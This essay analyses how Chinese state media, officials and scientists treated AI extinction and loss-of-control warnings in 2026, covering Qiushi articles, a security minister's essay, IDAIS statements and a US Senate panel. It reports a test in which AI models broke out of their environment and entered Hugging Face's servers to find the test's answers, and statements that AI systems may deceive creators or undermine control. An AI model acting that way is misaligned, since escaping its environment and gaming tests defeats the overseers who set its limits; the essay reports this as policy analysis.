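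Xi then told the conference that AI was a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Two days later the image appeared in the title of 求是网评论员's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), in which the "Qiushi website commentator" wrote that AI would stagnate without speed and be reckless without stability. On 22 July the overseas edition of People's Daily began a series of expert interviews on four questions Xi had posed. That same morning Guangming Online, the website of the Party newspaper Guangming Daily, republished the first interview, 人民日报海外版's *当机器开始思考，人类如何与之相处？* (2026) ("When machines begin to think, how should humans live with them?").

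Within a week, one speech had led to a commentator article, an interview and a reprint, all using Xi's phrases. This repetition is better evidence of an official line than the rank of any single article. Official media have not repeated warnings of human extinction in this way. The Qiushi website's commentator, the highest-ranking writer in that sequence after Xi, gave biased algorithms, information bubbles and misused data as examples of AI's risks, and did not mention machines escaping control.

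### September 2026, in date order

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic because the two companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who agreed with him and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%.

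The story reached Chinese readers within two days. On the morning of 10 September, Guangming Online carried a Global Times report with "doomsday warning" in its headline. The report, as translated in Cowhig's *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026), said three Anthropic researchers feared that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. It relied on the American outlet Axios and added that the researchers did not consider the danger imminent.

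That afternoon the news portal Phoenix carried a much longer and more dramatic article from Guancha (观察者网), *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026) ("OpenAI's chief scientist sounds the alarm"). It explained an essay that the scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published four days earlier. Guancha's writer compared AI researchers to gardeners who can feed a model but cannot explain how it grows, and reported Pachocki's admission that no laboratory had worked out how to monitor and align such systems.

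Both articles have little official authority, since one is a reprint of a Chinese report about an American report and the other comes from a commercial site. They show that Chinese censors were willing to let a mass audience read that AI might kill everyone, but not that any official agreed.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies coordinate to slow development of the most advanced models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him, which Catherine Thorbecke noted was rare in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026).

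Beijing rejected the proposal and by 15 September had dismissed the American alarm as "fearmongering". Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, attributes that word to the foreign ministry and adds that Chinese state media called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The ministry's word has more authority because it speaks for the government. "State media" is too vague to rank, since "Cold War playbook" could come from a People's Daily editorial or a Global Times columnist.

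In January, People's Daily printed Zeng Yi's advice to slow down slightly. Eight months later, officials rejected broadly similar advice from Dario Amodei. The danger had not become less serious in the meantime, and TC260 had recently written that AI's self-improvement might exceed human control. The responses most likely differed because of who gave the advice. Zeng had tied his to China's own diplomatic initiatives and did not say who should slow down. Amodei runs an American company that competes with Chinese ones, so officials could easily suspect that a coordinated slowdown would preserve its lead.

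The episode also counts against the theory that Beijing was using scientists like Zeng to signal that it would accept a slowdown. September would have been an excellent time to follow up, because the heads of three leading American companies had just asked for a slowdown. Beijing may still have used the scientists to show interest in cooperation on its own terms.

### Chen Yixin's six risks

On 13 September, the day after Amodei's proposal, Minister of State Security Chen Yixin published an essay in China Cyberspace, the Cyberspace Administration's magazine. Chen runs China's civilian intelligence service, as Chen Wenqing did when he wrote about development and security in 2020. Chen Yixin divided the dangers of AI into six kinds.

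The spy chief put political security first. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, quotes him as saying that AI was "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security". He meant that "hostile forces" could use it to mass-produce rumours cheaply. According to Lee, he was particularly worried that a convincing fake involving a senior leader could spread quickly and set off unrest. Cowhig (2026), in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, describes the same threat as mass-produced, persuasive text that appears to come from ordinary people.

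Chen also warned about cyberattacks, naming Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. He described how foreign spies could use AI to collect state and commercial secrets. He also objected that countries ahead in AI might invoke national security to impose controls and "monopolise" technical standards (Sizov, 2026, *Голова китайської розвідки попереджає про ризики, пов'язані зі штучним інтелектом*).

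Thorbecke pointed out that Chen did not mention human extinction. Chen called for stronger Party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring of risks, and more domestic technology, none of which would slow AI development.

Chen had probably finished the essay before Amodei spoke, since one day is very little time to write and clear a long ministerial essay on six categories of risk. Sizov reports no sign that anyone coordinated the timing. Still, the essay looked like a reply to Amodei, and *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) presented the warning and the rejection together.

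A signed article by a minister is good evidence of what the minister's organisation wants, but weaker evidence of what the whole government wants. A spy chief can be expected to write mostly about spies, hackers and subversion. Lee divides the Chinese bureaucracy into a "control" side, which includes Chen's ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, and a "speed" side, which includes the economic planning and industry ministries. The speed side is trying to raise the use of AI agents and devices above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. A smaller community works on the risks of the most advanced models, and Lee judges that it has far less institutional power than either side.

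Lee also notes that the Cyberspace Administration supervises the committee behind China's AI safety framework, which does cover loss of control. Within the same month, the regulator oversaw a framework that treats loss of control as a serious risk and published Chen's essay, which leaves out the most extreme form of that risk. Chen's omission therefore looks more like a result of his job than a decision by the state that the danger is imaginary. The order of his list is more informative, because the minister responsible for political security put it first for AI, as Xi does in his general doctrine.

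On 16 September China Daily, the state's English-language newspaper, covered the essay in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The headline contained nothing specific to China. The article led with "healthy and orderly development" and the need for a system to prevent risks, whereas foreign journalists had led with threats to the regime and American AI models that can hack.

Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, observed on 21 September that Chinese technology bosses and national leaders had remained discreet about runaway AI, unlike their American and European counterparts. That observation covers executives and politicians and should not be extended to scientists. Zeng appeared in a Qiushi video in August and gave his interview to Guangming Online in November. Whatever he said or did not say in September, he still had access to official media after the government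 rejected the American proposal.

Chinese readers may have found it easy to dismiss the warnings as foreign. Lily Kuo wrote in a New York Times report, which also ran in The Straits Times as *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), that AI doomsday feels remote and distinctly Western to many people in China. She suggested that China could respond to a rogue system by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and rounding up those responsible. A press that covers extinction mainly as something American researchers fear would strengthen the impression that the warnings are foreign, even if every article were accurate.

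### The "intelligence explosion" in Qiushi

*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that two months later, on 16 November 2026, a much more authoritative outlet, Qiushi, published an article warning of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI might form aims that conflict with what people expect of it and endanger humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, judged that no outlet of comparable authority had used stronger language about existential risk.

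The Qiushi article's term, 智能爆发, may not mean "intelligence explosion", AI researchers' phrase for a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that the people who started the process can no longer control it. The usual Chinese translation of that phrase is 智能爆炸, in which 爆炸 is the word for a bomb going off. *人类生存风险与前沿人工智能研究* (2026) ("Human existential risk and frontier AI research"), which the columnist 余华莘 published in August on the commercial portal Sina, uses 智能爆炸 for a stage at which automated researchers do ten years' work in one year or less. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely as an "intelligence burst", which could mean little more than a surge in ability. But the article's warning about conflicting goals and human survival is alarming under either reading.

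Sheehan's assessment compares the article with earlier ones, and it could be right even if policy has not changed. Within Qiushi's own output, the earlier articles support his assessment. In July its website ran a commentary on loss of control under the byline Zhong Yan, 钟言's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口"锅"？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame for AI possibly getting out of control?"). It called the risk real but attributed the idea of a threat to human existence to Elon Musk, and it appeared only on the website. In November the threat to human survival appeared in the journal itself.

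jacquesthibs raises the objection that readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and notes that it does not ask anyone to slow down. The answer depends largely on the byline. An article by a member of the leadership would come close to stating policy. One by the journal's editorial staff would commit a Central Committee publication to the claim, and one by a ministry official would show what that ministry feared. If the author was an academic, even "the journal's own view" would be too strong, because editors can print a scholar's opinion without sharing it. With the byline unknown, the safest conclusion is that Qiushi's editors considered the survival of humanity an acceptable subject for their readers, most of whom are Party officials.

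Another article Qiushi posted that day supports the cautious reading. In *人工智能时代，精神能力更加宝贵* (2026) ("In the age of AI, mental abilities are more precious"), the philosopher Zhou Guoping (周国平) wrote that AI is a machine built by people, not a new species. He saw no clear sign that it would become conscious, and thought its moral direction depended on the people who operate it. He added that an AI in Galileo's time would have insisted that the Sun goes round the Earth and found Galileo guilty, because AI accepts whatever most people already believe.

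Zhou does not discuss an intelligence explosion, and a machine without consciousness could still pursue harmful goals, but the two articles would leave a reader with very different ideas of what AI might become. Yang Jianlei had gone further in June in Red Flag Manuscripts (红旗文稿), a sister magazine of Qiushi. His contribution to *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026) ("The stronger AI gets, what do we need more?") treated panic about machines replacing humans as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement. The magazine's editors said the views were for readers' reference.

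Party theory journals printed both warnings about AI and doubts about such warnings in the same year. But their writers say almost the same thing about the principle that people must stay in control of AI. One would expect this if the leadership had settled on that principle but had not decided whether AI could end humanity.

The date has also attracted attention, because three days later Xi met President Trump at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, and Trump then announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". But Qiushi normally comes out on the 1st and 16th of every month, so its regular schedule explains the date. The editors could have chosen the subject with the summit in mind, perhaps to prepare Party members for the agreement, or they could equally have been filling an issue on AI they had planned months before.

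### Permission, usefulness and their limits

When an official outlet prints a scientist's warning, outsiders learn that somebody responsible for the outlet allowed it. This tells them more than a speech nobody stopped, because Party discipline also applies to those who publish "improper discussion". Permission for one article can still be narrow. In August 2026, the website of the journal Qiushi (求是网) gave Zeng, who is known for warning about extinction, a platform to discuss machine ethics in its video *人工智能的善与恶* ("The good and evil of AI"). The presenters introduced him with the puzzle of a car that cannot brake and must hit somebody, and promised viewers a programme that was fun and not tiring.

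Publication can also show that editors find a warning useful, and the surrounding text sometimes indicates their purpose. The clearest case is Zhong Yan's commentary. It retells a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI tested two models on finding and exploiting security flaws. The company had relaxed some safeguards to measure the models' full ability but gave them no direct internet access. The models broke out of the test environment, worked out that the AI platform Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and got into its servers. Zhong compares them to a pupil who climbs out of the examination room and searches the teacher's office for the answers.

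Zhong then moves from this accident to Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference and a comparison of governments. Zhong argues that European regulation holds back innovation, while the American approach leaves too much to the market and pays too little attention to safety, and treats the escape as proof of the American failing. This makes China's approach look like a sensible middle course. The warning supports an argument for Chinese policy, though this doesn't make the description of the incident false.

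Zhong cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, along with Musk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sceptic Yann LeCun, but mentions no Chinese scientist. If the Party had been cultivating Zeng or Andrew Yao as spokesmen on loss of control, a Qiushi commentary on that subject would have been an obvious place to quote them. The omission is only weak evidence that the Party was not doing so, and Zhong may have preferred foreign experts because they make criticism of America more convincing.

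It is much harder to tell from print whether the scientist or an official had the idea. An editor may ask a professor for an article, accept an unsolicited one, or copy something the professor said elsewhere, and the results can look the same. A shared byline at least shows that someone else helped write the text. *Leading Global AI Governance by Expanding the Supply of International Public Goods* (Xue and Chen, 2026), published on 20 August 2026, opens with the Shanghai conference. Xue Lan's coauthor, Chen Ying, works at a research centre for Xi Jinping Thought. Of all the texts by the eight speakers, this one is probably the closest to an official message, so it is poor evidence of how much Xue personally worries about the irreversible loss of control that he and his foreign coauthors described in *Science*.

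Sincerity is even harder to judge. A newspaper will print sincere and insincere warnings for the same reasons, so publication can't show whether a scientist believes the warning.

### Whose AI is the danger?

If official media print warnings mainly because they are politically useful, we would expect them to prefer warnings that blame foreign companies or support Chinese diplomacy over ones that criticise Chinese developers. The examples from 2026 mostly fit. Zhong blames OpenAI and American policy, the Global Times report is about Anthropic, and Chen singles out one model from each company. In the People's Daily dialogue with Zeng, Peng Fei complained about developed countries. Zhong also asks the world's leading AI companies to be cautious, which would include Chinese ones, but names no Chinese company.

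A writer worried about an intelligence explosion could have quoted Chinese companies. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

However, the pattern is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the best-documented incidents have been American. Suppose that 90% of the cases worth reporting (an invented figure) involve American companies, and that editors choose among them independently and without regard to nationality. Three articles, one each from Zhong, the Global Times reporter and Chen, would then name only American companies 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). The chance of an all-American run would fall below 5% only with 29 or more articles.

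The 90% may be partly a result of Chinese secrecy. According to Lee, DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for the most serious dangers but does not publish the results. Chinese developers also worry more about breaking the rules on political content than about distant catastrophes. Even an editor who wanted to be fair would therefore have less Chinese material to choose from.

The preference for cooperation is easier to see, but it doesn't extend to every kind of cooperation. Huan Yu Ping, Zeng and Xue all wrote or spoke in favour of global governance, and all three appeared in People's Daily. Amodei also proposed a form of international restraint, but the foreign ministry called it fearmongering. Official outlets seem to welcome cooperation through the United Nations or China's own initiatives, but to distrust it when an American company sets the terms.

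A serious accident involving a Chinese model would be a much better test of whether official media are biased. If People's Daily then interviewed Zeng about the company responsible, as Qiushi's website discussed OpenAI within days of OpenAI's disclosure, the charge of bias would be much weaker. If official outlets covered only foreign criticism of the accident and called it an attack on China, it would seem much more likely that they printed extinction warnings in 2026 because the warnings reflected badly on Americans.

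## Signing statements and speaking abroad

An editor can trim an interview, as China Daily's did with Zeng Yi's, but scientists who sign an international statement endorse the whole text, which foreigners helped to write. The signature is public and dated, and the signer can't later blame a reporter for misquoting them. Signatures are therefore better evidence than most speeches of what Chinese scientists will stand behind, though their value as evidence depends heavily on what the signers are asking for. A professor risks almost nothing by agreeing that human extinction would be bad, but could lose their career by asking for a halt to work that the government promotes.

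Between March 2023 and April 2026, well-known Chinese scientists signed at least eight such statements. Five came from IDAIS, a series of meetings that Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin founded with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. Each meeting has ended with a joint statement. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, supports the meetings.

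| Statement | What the signatories asked for | Signatories among the eight speakers | Nearest official Chinese position at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | No training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Zeng, Huang | A non-binding norm that humans should control AI |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Make the risk of extinction from AI a global priority | Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin | The same norm, which does not mention extinction |
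| IDAIS at Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Registration and audits of advanced models; a third of AI research spending for safety | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng | Support for an international AI body under the UN |
| IDAIS in Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Zeng, Huang, Fu | Human control and a stop button, with no list of banned abilities |
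| IDAIS in Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between countries, safety guarantees, money for verification research | Yao, Xue, Zeng, Fu, probably Zhang Ya-Qin | Warning and response mechanisms for AI risks |
| IDAIS in Shanghai, July 2025 | Compulsory safety testing; global red lines that others can verify | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue, Fu | A global governance framework with "broad consensus" |
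| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng, Xue | Nothing similar |
| IDAIS in London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyber and biological attacks by non-state actors | Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin | General support for international rules on AI |

The official positions come mostly from the statements that MIRI collected. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* gives the full lists of signatories for the first four IDAIS meetings. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the research group FAR.AI's website, labels many of the same people by meeting. Zhang Ya-Qin attended the Venice meeting, and FAR.AI's page labels him a signatory, but his name is missing from IDAIS's list.

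MIRI names Zeng as a signatory of the pause letter, and Logogram names Huang Tiejun. Communications Today's *Chinese experts back call by Musk, others for pause in AI race* describes a wider group of signatories from the mainland and Hong Kong. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) lists Zeng, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zhan Xianyuan of Tsinghua among the first 370 or so supporters of the extinction statement. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also lists Zhang Jianyi of the Beijing Electronic Science and Technology Institute. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin as supporters of the superintelligence statement, and Zeng has said he and Xue Lan backed it too.

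Press reports from the week of the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, in November 2023, describe a statement signed by several Chinese academics who were attending. It warned of an "existential risk to humanity" and called for an international regulator, compulsory registration and audits, instant shutdown procedures, and 30% of developers' research budgets to be spent on safety. This was very probably the first IDAIS statement, and so should not be counted as a ninth. IDAIS dates its text to 31 October, the day before the summit opened, and Yao and Bengio were signatories in both accounts. The spending demand is also nearly the same, since the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* puts it at a third.

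China's government joined the Bletchley Declaration, which committed its signatories to safe, "human-centric" AI and to international cooperation, but not to the scientists' registration scheme or spending target.

### Cheap and expensive signatures

The extinction statement is one sentence long and has no specific demands. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it and continued to build more powerful models. We therefore learn from Zeng's signature only that he was willing to be seen taking extinction seriously, which we already know from his speeches.

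The Beijing statement of March 2024 was much more specific, and some of its signatories had more to lose than professors. Thirteen people from Chinese institutions signed, including Zhang Peng, the chief executive of the AI company Zhipu, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. They agreed that nobody should develop systems that improve themselves autonomously. Zhipu's later ambition for a "fully self-training" model is hard to reconcile with that unless people approve each step. A company that develops such a system anyway faces no penalty, but critics can at least point to its chief executive's signature. Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, signed in Venice, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Individual Signatories* lists him among the first supporters.

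On the second day in Beijing, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. As the organiser, IDAIS may have described the meeting favourably. The officials' enthusiasm also didn't amount to a policy commitment, and two years later Xi was still asking for human control in general terms, without listing forbidden abilities. But the signatures are hard to describe as dissent, since the scientists told officials what they had signed and later signed more statements.

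The Shanghai statement of July 2025 comes closest to having an official endorsement. Its fifteen signatories from Chinese institutions included Wei Kai and Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry. By signing, they agreed that some existing AI systems show both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. Employees of a ministry's institute would presumably not have signed that if their superiors objected, so of all the signatures on these lists, theirs are the weakest evidence of independence.

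Two of the eight speakers, Zhou Bowen and Zeng, are not on the Shanghai list, though both might be expected there. Zhou attended the meeting, his laboratory co-hosted it, and two of the laboratory's researchers signed. Zeng had signed all three earlier statements. His absence is weak evidence of a change in his views, since he also backed the stronger superintelligence statement and may have missed the meeting for an ordinary reason.

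More Chinese people sign when the meeting is in China. IDAIS lists four Chinese signatories at Ditchley Park and eleven in Venice, compared with thirteen in Beijing and fifteen in Shanghai. The obvious explanation is that travel abroad is expensive and requires approval. The meetings in China also gave the scientists a chance to press their demands on Chinese officials and executives, which they would not have needed if their only audience were foreign.

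### Asking for a halt

The pause letter and the superintelligence statement are the hardest to explain if the scientists deliver messages for the state. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public and verifiable pause that included "all key actors". If laboratories would not agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. A Chinese signatory was therefore asking governments in general, including Beijing, to be ready to stop the most advanced AI training by law.

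Zeng was open about his interest in the letter in China. Within two weeks of its publication, two research centres he led had surveyed 566 people across the country about it, and they published the results as *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023).

The superintelligence statement goes further, because the prohibition it calls for has no end date. Almost 65,000 people had signed it by the time the Future of Life Institute published its newsletter that month. The newsletter listed Yao among the signatories, as well as a company executive named Peng Zhang, presumably the head of Zhipu.

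Beijing had shown no intention of stopping. If officials had used Yao's signature to suggest that it would stop, an American president could have exposed the bluff by accepting the offer, and Americans would have trusted Beijing's next offer less.

The state also had no control over who else supported the statement. Alongside Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, the supporters included Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). A propaganda office seems unlikely to have approved that list in advance.

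Russell, one of the supporters, offered a milder reading, saying that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and simply required adequate safety measures. A Chinese professor questioned by a dean could give the same answer and add that Xi also wants AI under human control. This makes signing less politically risky, though the text still contains the word "prohibition".

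Sceptics can reply that nothing changes in any Chinese laboratory when scientists like Yao sign, and that a real halt would mostly hurt the American companies that are ahead. Suppose the best American laboratory is twelve months ahead of the best Chinese one (an invented figure) and both obey the rules. If the American laboratory has to stop at its present level for six months, the Chinese laboratory halves the gap. If both must stop indefinitely just short of superintelligence, the American laboratory gets there first and has to wait, so the Chinese one eventually catches up, and would take the lead if it then ignored the prohibition.

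This explains well why Beijing might be happy to let scientists sign, but it explains less well who had the idea. A government that hoped to catch up during an American halt should have welcomed the slowdown that American executives proposed in September 2026, but Beijing rejected it. People who plan to cheat also have little reason to ask for inspectors, yet the Chinese signatories have repeatedly asked for checks that would catch a Chinese violation as readily as an American one. In Venice they asked for more research on how to check the safety claims of developers and states, and in Shanghai they asked for an international body to help verify the red lines.

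The request for verification isn't evidence either way about the state's role, because verification is easy to request while nobody knows how to do it. On balance, the calls for a halt are evidence against the idea that the state commissioned the warnings, but much weaker evidence against the idea that it tolerated them because it lost nothing by doing so.

### Terrorists and hackers in London

The fifth IDAIS meeting, at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, focused on AI-driven attacks. In the English and Chinese texts in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories predict that non-state actors with very few resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They expect biological misuse to follow on a slower timeline. The statement mentions loss of control, the main subject in Shanghai nine months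 earlier, only in its last paragraph, as one of the broader risks still to come.

This looks like a move to a safer subject. Terrorists and criminals threaten the Chinese state as much as any other, so a professor can warn about them without suggesting that China's own AI programme is dangerous. Chinese institutions were comfortable discussing such threats. In the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, called for more cooperation against the misuse of bioscience by non-state actors. Three months after London, Xi asked countries to "prevent abuses and malicious use" of AI.

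But the choice of subject has other good explanations. The signatories said AI systems could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser, which made cyberattacks the urgent problem that spring. Bengio and Russell also signed, and they had no need to please Beijing. The biological half was not new to Yao, either. He and Zeng are both listed in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*, with a note that affiliations do not imply institutional endorsement.

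The remedies are also not especially safe for a Chinese signatory to endorse. The London group said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release, and to write this into "a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". They thought delay particularly important for open-weight models, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them. Chinese companies are strong in open-weight models. The London demands would therefore inconvenience Chinese developers sooner than the prohibition on superintelligence that Yao had signed six months before, since no company has built superintelligence.

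The Chinese translation keeps all of this, including the legal compact and the sentence on loss of control. The clearest discrepancy is in the stakes, which are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in the English text but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. This is probably a translator's mistake, since an editor who wanted to calm Chinese readers would not have increased the number of deaths tenfold.

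So the threat described in London was politically safer to raise than the one described in Shanghai, but the proposed rules were, if anything, more demanding. One meeting is also too little evidence of a retreat from discussing superintelligence. Ten days after the meeting ended, Zeng appeared on screen in the US Capitol to discuss it.

### Bernie Sanders's panel

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders livestreamed a panel on the "existential threat" of AI. Xue and Zeng joined by video from China. The other guests were Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* has a transcript.

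Sanders asked whether Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating the chance that AI wipes out humanity. Zeng sided with those who worry and cited the superintelligence statement, which he summarised as "we should stop superintelligence". He added that a catastrophe could happen without superintelligence, because people already misunderstand present systems and trust them too much. His institute in Beijing had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found a human counterpart for each. He therefore saw AI as "a mirror" and said it had learned its bad behaviour from human data.

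Zeng's weakest argument was that mathematics may rule out a perfectly safe AI, for which he cited Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing. Their results show that no single method can settle every question about every program, but engineers can still prove particular properties of a particular system. His practical conclusion, that developers should make AI as safe as they can before going further, doesn't depend on this argument.

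Xue talked mostly about institutions. He blamed weak international efforts on uncertainty about the risks, technology that changes faster than rules, and geopolitics. He described Chinese regulation as quick and adaptable. Officials, he said, issue imperfect rules early, fix them later, work with companies and avoid heavy punishments unless the public is in clear danger. He admitted that the system "still has weaknesses and problems here and there". He called the idea of a US-China AI race an "inaccurate narrative" and asked the two countries to find "safe zones" for cooperation and to help poorer countries get access to AI.

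Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) reports that all four panellists thought the extinction warnings were not overstated. In Pekingnology's collection of the two Chinese speakers' remarks, only Zeng addresses whether the warnings are overstated.

Xue's institute published his answers two weeks later, in Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). The text differs slightly from what he said at the event. He described AI as a change that people must learn to "cope with", but the published version says "embrace". That version may come from notes he prepared, or somebody may have made the wording more positive afterwards. The institute did not hide the subject, however. Its own news report, which Tsinghua University posted on 6 May, called the event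 a joint warning about existential risk.

### The objections and the replies

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked the panel before it began, accusing Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI" in a post quoted in Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. He said the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". He also compared the invitation to asking Hugo Chávez for economic advice, according to Domino Theory's *Report alleges Chinese influence behind the AI data center pushback*. Bessent's objection does not depend on whether Xue and Zeng were sincere, and he would presumably have made it about any Chinese scientist.

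Michael Sobolik, a China specialist at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, was more measured. In Fox News' *Bernie Sanders plans schmooze with top Beijing AI experts, ignites backlash*, he said he respected Sanders's concerns but found them overstated, and that Americans should not "partner with foreign adversaries like the Chinese Communist Party" in discussing them. This objection depends on the two professors representing the Party. In the same article, Pat Harrigan, a Republican congressman, pointed to Tsinghua's Party ties and to Beijing's decision to block Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI company Manus. He thought Sanders was giving China a say over American AI even though China closely guards its own. In Fox's *McCormick calls Sanders AI cooperation with China crazy*, Senator Dave McCormick cited China's record of espionage and intellectual property theft.

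Sanders replied, according to Semafor, that if President Trump could sit down with Xi, American and Chinese scientists could sit down with each other. The comparison is imperfect because Trump would be bargaining for the United States, while the panel was advising its legislators. But the "seat at the table" Harrigan described was a video link to an audience of mostly congressional staff and activists, who made no decisions there. The administration was itself considering putting AI on the agenda for the coming summit in Beijing.

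Tegmark disputed the broader argument that competition with China rules out regulation. He told the panel that he had met a mother whose son killed himself after long exchanges with a chatbot, and that it made "absolutely no sense" to permit such products because of China. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* also quotes Sanders asking how anyone could ignore the world's leading AI scientists. In *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* on 11 May, Sanders used the panel to urge Trump and Xi to let scientists share technical information and draw up red lines.

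### State-linked posts and the missing instruction

Xue and Zeng hold posts with links to the state, as critics said. These links are well documented and include their committee work and Xue's advice to the State Council. But Fox News went too far in calling Xue and Zeng "officials".

Stoll adds in *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade* that Tsinghua works with the Chinese military and that hackers linked to the university targeted organisations in Alaska in 2018. The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Propaganda Outlets Jump Into Crusade Against Data Centers* calls Xue and Zeng "CCP-backed academics". Neither article connects the two men to the military work or the hacking.

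The second claim, that they spoke on instruction, is usually an insinuation. The posts they hold make it more plausible, because an official could easily reach them and they would find it hard to refuse, but don't show that anybody gave an order. Evidence of an order might be a leaked directive, an official who arranged the appearance, a script they shared with other Chinese speakers, or testimony from a colleague, but none of these critics offers any. The guest list also has an ordinary explanation, since Tegmark had signed IDAIS statements with Zeng at Ditchley Park and with Xue in Shanghai.

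The critics' strongest evidence concerns people other than the scientists. In June 2026, OpenAI announced in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that it had banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China. Rosen thought that this made Sanders's panel look "even more reprehensible". One cluster wrote social media comments blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs, and its operators told the chatbot to leave Xi out of the results. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, described campaigns on the same two subjects in the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026), which notes that they attracted "no authentic engagement".

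Xue and Zeng did not discuss electricity bills or tariffs. The connection is Sanders, who had proposed a moratorium on new data centres the month before the panel. Somebody in Beijing may well have been pleased to see him get attention. A separate report on Chinese influence, by a former adviser to Bessent, was also about data centres. Domino Theory cites the technology scholar Samm Sacks, who thought Chinese state media were probably exploiting existing American complaints.

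With no direct evidence, the two men's words are the best guide, and they suggest a different answer for each. Much of what Xue said could have come from a Chinese diplomat, including his points that innovation and safety should be balanced, that talk of a race is misleading, and that developing countries' needs matter. He may have been following guidance, or he may believe in a policy that he helped to write. Zeng praised Chinese rules that protect children from chatbots, which any ministry would have liked. But he also wanted to stop superintelligence, and less than five months later the foreign ministry dismissed a milder proposal as fearmongering, so it seems unlikely that officials scripted his remarks.

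Both men spoke on a livestream from inside China, and Xue's university, Tsinghua, then advertised the event. The authorities must therefore have been at least willing to allow it, and Tsinghua was happy to take some credit.

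## What the warnings leave out

Sceptics can also judge Chinese scientists by what they do not say. They can argue that scientists who feared AI and could speak freely would also warn about state surveillance, the Party's use of AI to hold power, Chinese military AI and the conduct of Chinese companies, and that some would ask China to stop developing advanced AI. On this view, scientists who warn about extinction but avoid all five subjects are, at best, staying within the state's limits.

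The argument needs the subjects to be missing, and some of them are not.

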